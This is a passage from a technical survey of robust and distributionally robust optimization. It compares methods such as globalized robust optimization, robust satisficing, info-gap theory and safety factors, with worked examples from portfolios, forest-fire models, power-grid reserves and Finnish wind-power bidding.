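Diversification improves the worst-case return only if enough stocks avoid their worst outcomes. At Γ = 40, the diversified portfolio has a worst-case return of 12.68%, compared with 12.67% for stock 1 alone. At Γ = 41, the diversified portfolio's worst-case return drops to 12.58%, while stock 1's stays the same because only one stock can go wrong.

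Suppose the company behind stock 1 goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless. The model excludes this, since the worst return it allows for stock 1 is a gain of 12.67%. With Γ = 40 the investor loses 4.3% of the money invested, and with Γ = 41 the investor loses all of it. If every company is equally likely to go bankrupt, the expected loss from bankruptcy is the same for both portfolios. But only the investor who chose Γ = 41, the more cautious setting, can lose everything in a single bankruptcy.

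Diversification provides a margin of safety here, but neither the objective nor the uncertainty set directly requires it. The solution is diversified at moderate uncertainty budgets because that helps against the outcomes in the set, but not once diversifying stops helping.

A Wasserstein ball can have the opposite effect. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove that for a broad class of risk measures, the best portfolio approaches equal holdings of every asset as the radius of the ball grows. Under their conditions, the worst distribution in a ball of radius κ raises the risk of a portfolio *w* by exactly

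*C*κ‖*w*‖,

where *C* depends on the risk measure and ‖*w*‖ is a norm, a measure of the overall size of the holdings. Among portfolios that invest the same total, equal holdings have the smallest norm. With 150 stocks and the ordinary Euclidean norm, it is about 0.08 for equal holdings and 1 for a single stock. When κ is large enough, this term outweighs anything the investor believes about particular stocks. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, find similar behavior for investors who maximize expected utility.

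An investor with equal holdings in 150 companies loses 0.7% of the money invested when one of them fails, even if the investor never considered the possibility of bankruptcy. Still, Pflug and colleagues don't recommend equal holdings in general, and they note that their result doesn't guarantee the same behavior under the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

What the investor is unsure about also matters. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, observe that investors can often estimate the distribution of each asset's returns accurately. Suppose an investor knows these distributions but wants complete protection against joint movement, kind (b), and so allows for every possible dependence between the assets. In the worst case, all the assets suffer their largest losses together. The portfolio's conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is then the weighted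 average of the assets' own CVaRs, so an investor who minimizes it and can't sell short puts everything into the single asset with the lowest CVaR.

Calling a plan robust means little without naming the ambiguity set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*) warn that some distributionally robust plans are more fragile than the nominal plan. They measure fragility by how quickly the worst-case expected cost rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow. That rate depends on the standard deviation of the plan's cost for small balls based on smooth divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, and on the gap between the plan's highest and lowest possible costs for total variation.

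These measures can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose one plan costs 104.9 on one day in 1,000 and 4.9 on the rest, while another costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both cost 5 on average. The first is more robust by the divergence measure because its standard deviation is 3.2, compared with 5 for the second. It is far more fragile by total variation because the gap between its highest and lowest costs is 100, compared with 10 for the second.

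Making the set large enough to include everything conceivable makes the guarantee vacuous, as Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. In their example, a company chooses a location for a hub, and each customer's frustration grows with the square of the distance to it. If the company protects against every possible distribution of customers over a region, the best location is the center of the region, no matter where the customers probably are. The company can guarantee only that average frustration won't exceed that of a customer at the farthest edge. The problem is especially severe for machine learning predictions, which are often accurate but have provable error bounds many times larger than their typical error.

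### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle use the term highly optimized tolerance for systems that design or evolution has made efficient and robust to expected disturbances, but that are, as a result, extremely sensitive to unexpected ones. In their forest-fire model, the designer maximizes yield, the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark lands. One of their procedures starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. On a 32 by 32 grid, this procedure reaches yields above 0.9.

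A forest planted at random can't come close to that. Once trees cover about 59% of the sites, a connected cluster stretches across the whole grid, and one spark can burn most of the forest. The random forest's performance doesn't depend on where the sparks fall, and one extra tree makes almost no difference to it. But this is a poor sort of robustness, because the random forest has no carefully placed firebreaks to lose and, at high densities, burns under any pattern of sparks. It would be fairer to compare the designed forest with one that has the same number of firebreaks, placed with less reliance on the forecast.

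For that comparison, we can use a result from *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002). Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved a continuous version of the model and found that, in two dimensions, the best area for a patch of trees is proportional to *p*^(−2/3), where *p* is the local density of sparks. Suppose the designer expects one half of a forest to get 1,000 times as many sparks as the other. The best patches in the half with fewer sparks are then 100 times as large, say 100 hectares instead of 1. The table compares this tuned layout with two others that use the same total length of firebreak.

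| Patch sizes in the busy and quiet halves | Average loss if the forecast is right | Average loss if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 hectares (tuned) | 1.1 hectares | 50.5 hectares |
| 3.3 hectares in both | 3.3 hectares | 3.3 hectares |
| 1.6 and 10 hectares | 1.6 hectares | 5.8 hectares |

Compared with equal patches, tuning reduces the loss by two-thirds if the forecast is right and makes it 15 times as large if the sparks fall evenly. Only a large forecast error makes tuning worse than equal patches. The designer expects about 0.1% of sparks to land in the quiet half, and the tuned layout remains better until that share passes 2.3%. A tree growing in a firebreak is harder to defend against because it is a wrong response, kind (d), which no forecast of sparks includes. If the tree joins two of the largest patches, one fire can burn 200 hectares of the tuned forest, compared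 with 6.6 hectares of the forest with equal patches.

Newman and colleagues object that Carlson and Doyle's designer cares only about the average yield. A designer who dislikes large losses would make the biggest patches smaller, as in the table's last row. In their simulations on a larger grid, the average yield was 0.904 without risk aversion, 0.900 with a fairly strong aversion and 0.888 with a stronger one. This was enough to rule out fires that destroy the whole forest. They conjecture that smaller patches also limit the damage from gaps in the firebreaks and from changes in the pattern of sparks. The last row supports their conjecture about the sparks. Capping patches at 10 hectares adds half a hectare to the loss if the forecast is right, but prevents almost nine-tenths of the loss if the sparks fall evenly.

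Carlson and Doyle also offered the model as an explanation for power laws, distributions in which huge events are much more common than under a normal distribution. This part of their theory looks weaker. Newman and colleagues derive a slope of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution of fire sizes. The slope was roughly −1 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations and is about −1/2 for real forest fires. *Re-inventing Willis* adds that the generalized model produces a power law of failure sizes only because it assumes other power laws. Neither criticism affects the trade-off in the table, which involves no power law.

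Later work makes broader claims. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle argue that specialized structure and "robust yet fragile" behavior are inevitably linked. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), Alderson and Doyle argue that complexity arises mainly to make systems robust and can then become a new source of fragility. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (2008), Nayak, Salim and colleagues looked for the pattern in three models of how cells divide, and report that the fragile mechanisms are targets of drugs in cancer trials. This fits the theory, though a part could be fragile for reasons other than optimization.

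*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise result for networks with linear dynamics. It shows that robustness to changes in the network's own parameters trades off against performance, such as how well the network responds to signals or filters noise, so no design can maximize both.

"Inevitably" is too strong for buffers that an operator can buy. Adding 3 units of headroom to the robust plan gives (8, 3), which costs 11 and survives all three events in the two-buffer table. The robust plan dropped the headroom because it cost money and overvoltage wasn't on the list of events, not because protecting against lost generation made the grid more vulnerable to overvoltage. The trade-off is unavoidable when the total is fixed, as it is for the firebreaks, where every meter added in the busy half has to come from the quiet one.

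### The floor that model error puts under risk

Even a planner who accepts all of this might hope to make the remaining risk negligible by choosing a very large budget. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that can't work beyond a certain point. A calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the event that the argument is sound, then

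P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

The calculation gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe *X* if the argument *A* is sound. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the true probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

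For a robust plan, *A* means that the model's assumptions, such as independent errors, are correct. Suppose the model is wrong in one case in 1,000 and the plan fails in 10% of those cases. The total risk is then at least 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, however small the violation bound is.

Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem shows where this floor starts to dominate. The table gives their violation bounds for several budgets and the resulting limits on total risk, both in failures per million.

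| Γ | Value given up | Violation bound | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | 1.54% | 5,710 | 5,804 |
| 48.1 | 1.98% | 435 | 535 |
| 59.4 | 2.43% | 18 | 118 |
| 82.0 | 3.29% | 0.005 | 100 |
| 116.0 | 4.47% | 0.0000000002 | 100 |

Raising Γ reduces the actual risk only up to about 53, where the bound equals the floor. Beyond that, it improves only the bound. Going from 59.4 to 82 reduces the knapsack's value by another 0.86% and lowers the limit from 118 to 100. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of even more extreme probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, at a conference on catastrophic risks.

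The floor depends on two guesses. Ord and colleagues support the guess of one in 1,000 with error rates in science. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in around 88% of them. These rates don't measure how often optimization models are wrong, but they suggest that one in 1,000 is too low. If the model is wrong in one case in 100, the floor rises to 1 in 1,000 and the knapsack planner should stop at a Γ of about 45.

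For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. But when the calculated figure is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, the floor hardly matters for the failure rates of 1% to 5% that chance constraints typically allow, because adding 0.01% to 5% makes no practical difference to a planner.

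Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could justify a low estimate. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the risk from flawed reasoning. If two independent models are each wrong in one case in 1,000, both are wrong in only one case in a million. But true independence is hard to get. For example, two models of the Spanish grid would have been wrong on the same day if both assumed that generators would follow the voltage-control rules.

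The 10% also depends on the plan, and optimization can raise it. If the operator mistakenly left out overvoltages that need 3 units of headroom, the robust plan fails under all of them, while the habitual plan survives them.

The risk from events outside the model can also fall if the extra protection happens to use the right buffer. Suppose that whenever the model is wrong, a single cause moves all 200 equal errors in the earlier constraint together. The plan then fails with probability (1 − Γ/200)/2, which is 29.5% for a Γ of 82 and 21% for a Γ of 116. If the model is wrong in one case in 1,000, the larger budget lowers the total risk from about 295 to 210 per million. Under the violation bound, which assumes independent errors, the improvement is about 0.005 per million.

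## Methods that aim to protect beyond the chosen set

Ordinary robust optimization does not limit how badly a plan may fail just outside its uncertainty set. Several methods try to control those failures, most by allowing more damage the further events are from what the planner expected. In a much older approach, engineers set the size of a safety margin by rule.

### Letting violations grow slowly

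A communication network illustrates the problem. Carrying the traffic of an exceptional day with the same short delays as everyday traffic would cost too much, but losing part of that traffic altogether would also be unacceptable. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, therefore treat the uncertainty set *U* as the normal range of the data and require, for all data ζ,

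violation of the constraint ≤ α × dist(ζ, *U*).

Inside the normal range the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold exactly. Outside it, the violation may be at most α times the distance. With a very large α, the method reduces to ordinary robust optimization. Later papers call the method globalized robust optimization.

The planner has to supply the normal range, a value of α for each constraint and a way of measuring distance. Different parts of the data, such as domestic and international traffic, can have different values of α. The planner also specifies which data are physically possible, and the method excludes all others.

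Suppose the operator in the two-buffer example takes generation losses of 0 to 8 as normal and considers losses of up to 20 possible. With α = 0.5, a loss of 20 may cause a shortfall of at most 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the plan holds 14 units of reserve. An ordinary robust plan for losses of up to 14 holds the same amount, so with a single fixed buffer, the globalized method is only another way to choose the size of the set.

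The rule has more effect when a constraint contains many uncertain numbers. Bertsimas and Sim's investor put everything into stock 1 once the budget of uncertainty reached 41. If the distance is the sum of the changes in the stocks' returns, the rule holds when the portfolio is robust in the ordinary sense and no stock makes up more than a share α of the portfolio. This is because an additional fall in one stock's return lowers the portfolio's return by that amount times the stock's share. With α = 0.05, the investor holds at least 20 stocks and loses at most 5% of the money if one company goes bankrupt, even though the uncertainty set excludes bankruptcy.

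This protection, like that of a Wasserstein ball, depends on how distance is measured. If distance is instead the largest change in any one return, an α of 1 or more adds nothing to ordinary robust optimization. A smaller α then rules out every portfolio if returns can fall without limit.

*Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) extends the idea to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), using a distance function that accounts for outcomes outside the range the planner first assumed.

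### Fixing a target instead of a set

Planners often find it easier to say what cost they could accept than how far the future might differ from the past. In robust satisficing, introduced by Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, the planner names an acceptable expected cost τ, and the software finds the plan with the smallest *k* such that

E_P[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)] ≤ τ + *k* × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

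Here P̂ is the record and d is usually the Wasserstein distance. The number *k* is the plan's fragility, the rate at which its expected cost may rise above the target as the true distribution moves away from the record. The planner needs no ambiguity set. Planners often set the target τ a fixed percentage above the lowest expected cost that any plan achieves on the record.

The operator's 100-day record shows how this differs from DRO. The lowest expected cost on that record was 4.8, with 4 units of reserve. If no loss can exceed 20, robust satisficing gives these plans:

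| Target expected cost | Reserve chosen | Fragility *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 18.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

With DRO, the reserve jumps from 4 units to 20 at a radius of 0.76. Every amount in between is equally good at that radius, so an operator who tries different radii will probably never see a plan with 7.4 units, while one who sets a target of 8 gets that plan immediately.

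The two methods nevertheless have the same family of solutions if both use the Wasserstein distance and the cost is convex, as *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) proves. The radius that matches a target τ is −1 divided by the slope of *k* at τ. In the operator's example, *k* falls by about 1.32 per unit of τ between 4.8 and 20, so every target in that range matches the same radius, 1/1.32, or about 0.76.

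The equivalence can fail for yes-or-no decisions. In an example that Wang and colleagues adapt from Long, Sim and Zhou, a planner must accept at least one of three options. Option A should earn 1 but could do 5.5 worse, B should earn 1 but could do 7 worse, and C should break even but could do 3 worse. If a robust planner sets the budget of uncertainty Γ below 0.5, the best choice includes both A and B. Above 0.5, it is C alone. No budget leads to A without B. But a planner with a target profit of 0.5 does choose A without B, because its shortfall is at most 5 per unit of Γ, compared with 5.5 for A and B together. C alone can't reach the target even if nothing goes wrong.

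Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, prove a guarantee for the case in which the future differs from the past. With high probability, the expected cost is at most

τ + *k* × (sampling error + distance between the past and future distributions).

The proof assumes a light-tailed distribution and a limit on how steeply the cost can rise with the data. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage over DRO, where the planner has to enlarge the ball until it contains the future distribution. But Wang and colleagues point out that wherever the two methods are equivalent, any bound proved for one applies to the other, because both produce the same plan.

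The practical advantage lies in choosing the setting. In a simulated regression problem with a shifted distribution, Li and colleagues found that the best results of the two methods were similar. When they moved each setting up to 15% from its best value, the error reached 0.30 for DRO and stayed near 0.125 for robust satisficing. (A 15% change in a target isn't directly comparable to a 15% change in a radius, so the figures may exaggerate the difference.)

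Whether robust satisficing or DRO performs better also depends on the problem. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) compares them for a seller who doesn't know how much buyers would pay. Both methods lead to the same family of randomized prices. Robust satisficing earned more when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when ample data left little ambiguity, and DRO earned more otherwise.

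Robust satisficing can also fail to add a margin, for the same reason as DRO. If the operator's losses have no upper limit, every plan has a fragility of 20. With a target of 6, any reserve between 2.8 and 5.5 units is then optimal, so the method does not favor a larger reserve.

The guarantee covers only the expected cost, as DRO's does. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a version that limits how far the actual cost exceeds the target, in proportion to the prediction error. This would be more useful to an operator worried about a single disastrous day.

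### How wrong can the best guess be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for planners who don't know how large their errors might be. The planner supplies a best guess, a family of sets that expand around it as a number α rises from zero, and the worst acceptable result. A plan's robustness is the largest α for which it still gives an acceptable result for every outcome in the corresponding set. The planner chooses the most robust plan, without using probabilities.

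Suppose the operator has 10 units of buffer to divide between reserve, *r*, and voltage headroom, *v*. The best guess is a generation loss of 4 and no voltage disturbance, and either figure may be too low by up to α. The plan needs *r* ≥ 4 + α and *v* ≥ α, so the largest possible α is 3, with 7 units of reserve and 3 of headroom. The plan includes headroom even though the best guess is no voltage disturbance. But if the model leaves out voltage disturbances altogether, all 10 units go to reserve and the calculated robustness rises from 3 to 6.

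Ben-Haim (2010) distinguishes info-gap choice from choosing the plan with the best worst case. Suppose that, with errors of up to α, one plan earns at least 9 − α and another earns at least 11 − 2α. A planner who expects errors of up to 3 and wants the best worst case chooses the first plan, which guarantees 6 instead of 5. A planner who needs to earn at least 8 and wants to tolerate the largest errors chooses the second, which meets that requirement with errors of up to 1.5 instead of 1. Ben-Haim accepts that methods for computing one answer can often compute the other, and that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice over a suitable set.

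Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap decision theory for years. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the theory can't, even in principle, deal with the severe uncertainty for which its supporters recommend it. In a later working paper, *Risk Analysis 101* (2012), he equates the theory's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", a measure of local robustness from around 1960, and ridicules the idea of using it for unknown unknowns.

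The objection to info-gap theory is that it searches outward from the best guess and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects how it ranks plans. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), on Sniedovich's website, gives an example in which the theory ranks a plan that fails over most of the range of possibilities above one that succeeds over most of it.

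Something similar could happen on a power grid. Suppose the best guess is a generation loss of 4, and losses of up to 20 are possible. Plan A holds 8 units of reserve. Plan B holds 7 units and has an emergency connection to a neighboring grid that switches on at a loss of 8 and covers losses up to 20. Plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory because it can withstand an error of 4 in the best guess, compared with 3 for plan B. But plan A fails for every loss above 8, while plan B fails only for losses between 7 and 8.

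Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually expand without limit. The best guess influences the decision, but the theory doesn't assume that the guess is correct. Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, the most robust plan is also the most likely to succeed.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The family of sets may be unlimited, but the calculation for plan B still stops at an error of 3. The objection matters less when a larger disturbance is always worse, because a plan that fails at one disturbance then fails at every larger one. This is the case for a plan with fixed reserve and no emergency connection. Even then, the best guess can determine how the operator divides the money between the buffers. With a best guess of 1 for the generation loss and 3 for the voltage disturbance, the operator would split the same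 10 units into 4 of reserve and 6 of headroom.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask more generally whether the appeal of satisficing under deep uncertainty depends on probabilities that its supporters claim not to use. For example, preferring a plan that tolerates an error of 4 to one that tolerates an error of 3 seems most reasonable if large errors are less likely than small ones, which is a judgment about probability.

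### Doubting every model on the list

A planner may be unsure which of several models is right and also suspect that all of them are wrong. The economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci treat these as separate doubts in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Written for losses instead of utilities, one version of their rule chooses the plan that minimizes

max over P of [E_P[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)] − λ × the divergence of P from the nearest listed model].

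The opponent may use a distribution that isn't on the list, but incurs a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the list. A small λ expresses strong doubt about the models. As λ becomes very large, only the listed models matter, and the planner prepares for the worst of them.

With one model Q and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expression becomes λ ln E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)], which gives large losses extra weight. If the operator uses the 100-day record as the model and sets λ to 20, the best plan holds about 6.3 units of reserve. A smaller λ, which represents stronger doubt about the model, raises the reserve toward 8, the largest loss in the record, but never above 8, for the same reason as with a Kullback-Leibler ball. The operator can prepare for a loss of 9 only by including a model that allows one.

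Another approach assumes that most outcomes follow the reference distribution but a small share ε could come from anywhere. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use this contamination model, in which ε can represent the probability that the source of information is unreliable. (A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the planner considers plausible.) The worst expected loss is

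(1 − ε) × the expected loss under the reference distribution + ε × the largest possible loss.

If losses have no upper limit, the second term is infinite, so the method can't distinguish between plans. Chen and colleagues therefore use the data to find a "bulk set" that contains most of the probability, allow contamination only inside it, and bound the effect of the remaining outcomes separately.

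Suppose the operator's bulk set contains losses from 0 to 8 and ε is 5%. Once the plan holds 4 units of reserve, the worst-case probability of needing another is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. This exceeds the 1-in-20 threshold, so the plan holds 8 units.

Certifying a bulk set takes a lot of data. With *m* observations set aside for certification and confidence 1 − δ, the planner can at best certify that the probability outside the set is no more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)). At 95% confidence, this bound is 19% with 50 days of data. Reducing it to 1% would take about 18,400 days, or 50 years. The rare outcomes that matter most to a grid operator may well lie outside the set, where the method relies on a separate assumption.

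Gotoh and colleagues also use their fragility measures, which can rank plans in opposite orders, to improve the system itself. In their inventory problem, a contract that lets a retailer return unsold stock makes the expected cost rise less sharply when the demand forecast is wrong. This can work better than ordering more cautiously. But the measures capture only the effect of small departures from the reference distribution, so a plan that ranks well may still do badly under a large one.

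### A state for what nobody has thought of

All these methods need a list of variables. Economists who study unawareness ask how people should plan when they know their list is incomplete.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Karni and Vierø propose a rule for adding a newly discovered possibility to the list. People take its probability from the old possibilities in proportion, so the old ones keep their relative probabilities. If an operator thinks that losing a power station is twice as likely as losing a particular line, they would still think so after learning that data centers can disconnect all at once.

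In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø add a catch-all consequence that stands for everything a person can't yet describe. They derive its probability and utility from the person's choices. For example, someone who pays to avoid unfamiliar options may give the catch-all a low utility. The method describes the person's attitude toward the unknown but doesn't show that the attitude is sensible.

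A catch-all state doesn't protect anything by itself. Suppose the operator gives it a probability of 2% and a damage of 500 under every plan. This adds 10 to each plan's expected cost and leaves the choice unchanged. The catch-all affects the choice only if the operator also estimates how much each buffer would help in an event that nobody has described.

Suppose a unit of headroom costs 1 and would prevent all the damage in one of every five such events. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.2 × 500 = 2, so it is worth buying. If it would help in only one of every 20, the benefit is 0.5 and it is not worth buying. The optimizer will keep or remove the headroom depending on the fraction of these events in which it would help, which cannot be determined from any description of the event.

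Grant and Quiggin argue in *Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness* (2013) that people who have often encountered events their models left out can infer that their present model is incomplete too. The Good-Turing method, which Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If an operator has recorded 300 disturbances, including six kinds that occurred only once, the estimated probability that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is 6/300, or 2%. The operator could also check which buffers earlier surprises drew on. Both approaches assume that future surprises will resemble past ones, and neither indicates how large the next one will be. Operators can also reduce what the catch-all has to cover by searching for failures to add to the list.

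*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) uses data about one system to help with probabilities in another, but the possible outcomes in the second system must still be listed from the start. Its example is a policymaker in a pandemic who knows little about who might infect whom but has data from a social network. An ordinary Wasserstein distance can't compare the two networks because there is no natural distance between a point in one and a point in the other. The paper instead uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one network with those within the other.

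### Safety factors and fixed floors

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can withstand and the load its designers expect. A beam with a factor of 1.5 can carry 1.5 times its expected load. A reserve floor is a fixed minimum for a buffer, such as "headroom at least 3". Both set the size of a margin without requiring a list of the events that might use it.

In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), Doorn and Hansson defend the older practice of using safety factors. Engineers use these to guard against heavier loads or weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human mistakes. Designers can often estimate probabilities for the loads and materials, but they rarely have a meaningful probability for an unknown way of failing or a mistake in the theory. A design that relies only on calculated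 probabilities tends to leave these out, while the extra strength from a safety factor is there whatever the cause. Doorn and Hansson see the two approaches as complementary, since probabilities are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures.

The carry-over condition supports their argument because it depends only on how much an event draws on each buffer, so a planner can protect against undescribed events by enlarging the buffers directly. Suppose a robust plan covers losses of up to 8 and disturbances of up to 5, and the operator multiplies its buffers by 1.5. The plan then holds 12 units of reserve and 7.5 of headroom. If each unit of headroom delivers only two-thirds of the expected relief, the 7.5 units still cover a disturbance of 5.

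The table shows which of the four kinds of unmodeled contingency each approach can cover. It assumes the planner hasn't added a missing variable or a suspected fault to the model.

| Approach | (a) Range | (b) Joint movement | (c) Missing variable | (d) Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalized robust optimization | Yes, with growing violations | Yes, with growing violations | No | No |
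| Robust satisficing | Yes, with a growing expected cost | Yes, with a growing expected cost | No | No |
| Info-gap theory | Up to the first failure | Up to the first failure | No | No |
| Misspecification aversion with Kullback-Leibler divergence | Only values that a listed model allows | Only combinations that a listed model allows | No | No |
| Contamination inside a bulk set | Within the bulk set | Within the bulk set | No | No |
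| Catch-all state | If the planner values a buffer in it | If the planner values a buffer in it | If the planner values a buffer in it | If the planner values a buffer in it |
| Safety factor or floor | Up to the size of the buffer | Up to the size of the buffer | If the event draws on that buffer | Up to the size of the buffer |

Of the methods in the table, safety factors and floors protect against the widest range of omitted events, but they require large margins. Adding 10% to every uncertain coefficient amounts to Soyster's full protection, which in the earlier 200-term constraint takes about six times the margin needed for independent errors. If the model wrongly assumes independence and a common cause moves all the errors together, nearly all of that margin is necessary.

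The same safety factor can also leave very different chances of failure. Suppose two beams can each carry 1.5 times their average load, and the loads are normally distributed. The chance of an overload is about 3 in 10 million if the load's standard deviation is 10% of its average, as on the first beam, but nearly 5% if it is 30%, as on the second. Modern structural codes reduce this unevenness by setting separate factors for different loads and materials, which engineers often choose using probabilistic methods. This makes the factors more efficient but also more dependent on the models whose errors they should cover.

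A safety factor or floor covers only the quantity that someone chose, as with the regulator's rule of "reserve at least 8". A safety factor has a further weakness because it multiplies a calculated requirement. If the model contains no voltage disturbances, the calculated need for headroom is zero, and multiplying it by 1.5 leaves it at zero. A floor of 3 units would keep the headroom even though nothing in the model uses it.

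An optimizer will also choose the cheapest plan that satisfies the rule as written. Suppose a floor requires 8 units of reserve and counts each power station at its official capacity. Reliable stations charge 1 per unit, while old stations charge 0.8 but deliver only 60% of their capacity when called on. The optimizer buys all 8 units from the old stations for 6.4. This plan meets the floor, but its real reserve is 4.8 units, slightly less than the 5 that the operator used to hold out of habit. The operator could close this gap by counting only the output that stations deliver in surprise tests, as long as the tests resemble a real emergency.

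## Tests of robust plans on energy, finance and medical problems

Researchers usually test robust plans by computer. They calculate a plan from part of the data, test it on simulated or held-back outcomes, and compare its results with a simpler plan's. Good results are evidence that the plan protects against unmodeled events only if the test outcomes were outside the set it was designed to protect against and were not used to choose that set.

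In an influential early test, *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013) applied robust optimization to unit commitment, the decision about which power stations to start for the next day, on the grid run by ISO New England. They chose the stations in advance and adjusted each station's output once demand was known. Using simulated demand, they compared this plan with the usual practice of adding reserve to a nominal plan. The robust plan's costs were lower, steadier and less sensitive to the distribution of simulated demand. Changing that distribution tested the plan against wrong assumptions about demand only.

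### Bidding wind power in Finland

A wind producer in Finland has to promise by noon how much energy it will deliver in each hour of the next day. Aolaritei, Bangoura and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging against Black Swans in Day-Ahead Energy Markets*, tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on this decision. They used market prices from January 2017 to January 2021 and forecasts from the energy company Fortum. If *N* is the amount promised and *W* the amount produced, the profit for an hour is

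*S* × *N* − *U* × max(*N* − *W*, 0) + *D* × max(*W* − *N*, 0).

The market pays the producer the spot price *S* for the energy it promised. The producer pays the up-regulation price *U* to cover a shortfall and receives the down-regulation price *D* for a surplus. Normally *U* is above *S* and *D* is below it.

Under the simple plan in this test, a producer promises to deliver the average forecast. This works well in most hours, but the up-regulation price occasionally jumps. The price exceeded €200 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 0.68% of hours and €3,000 in five hours out of about 35,000. In spring 2020, one spike cost a producer following the simple plan more than €2 million within a few hours.

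Aolaritei and colleagues call these spikes black swans, a popular name for rare, damaging events that nobody can foresee. The up-regulation price is a variable in their model, although nobody could have predicted the hour of a spike. They let each variable range up to 20% beyond its historical limits, so the outcome space easily includes the spikes. Because the spikes are large values of a modeled quantity, they are the mildest version of kind (a).

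The spikes also helped set the level of protection. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball, in which the largest probability of a distant outcome is the radius divided by the distance. Aolaritei and colleagues therefore multiplied various price levels by how often the price had exceeded them. The products were about 1.3 for €200 and 0.4 for €3,000, so they tested radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They counted prices from all four years, including spring 2020. They also built the reference distribution for each tested season from all the other seasons, so a bid for 2017 could depend on prices from 2020.

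The table shows how the robust plan's profit differed from that of the simple plan. The last column is an unweighted average.

| Radius | Spring 2020 | Average of the other 16 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +21.0% | −0.2% |
| 1 | +22.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.5 | +22.6% | −0.6% |

In individual seasons other than spring 2020, the difference ranged from −2.5% to +0.8%. The robust plan therefore gave up little in those seasons, but the case for it depends heavily on spring 2020. Aolaritei and colleagues count five major spikes over the four years and report that the robust plan had no significant advantage in some of them, because the method guards against spikes on average rather than against each one. Guarding against each would take a radius in the thousands, which they consider unprofitable. Part of the gain in spring 2020 came from many smaller spikes of €200 to €300.

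The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the simple plan ignores prices. Suppose the spot price is €40, the up-regulation price €60 and the down-regulation price €30. Promising one more MWh earns an extra €10 if the wind supplies it and loses €20 if it doesn't, so the producer should promise more until the chance of falling short reaches one in three. The simple plan promises the average forecast, which has a one in two chance of falling short if forecast errors are symmetric. Even without an ambiguity set, a producer who knows typical prices will promise less than that.

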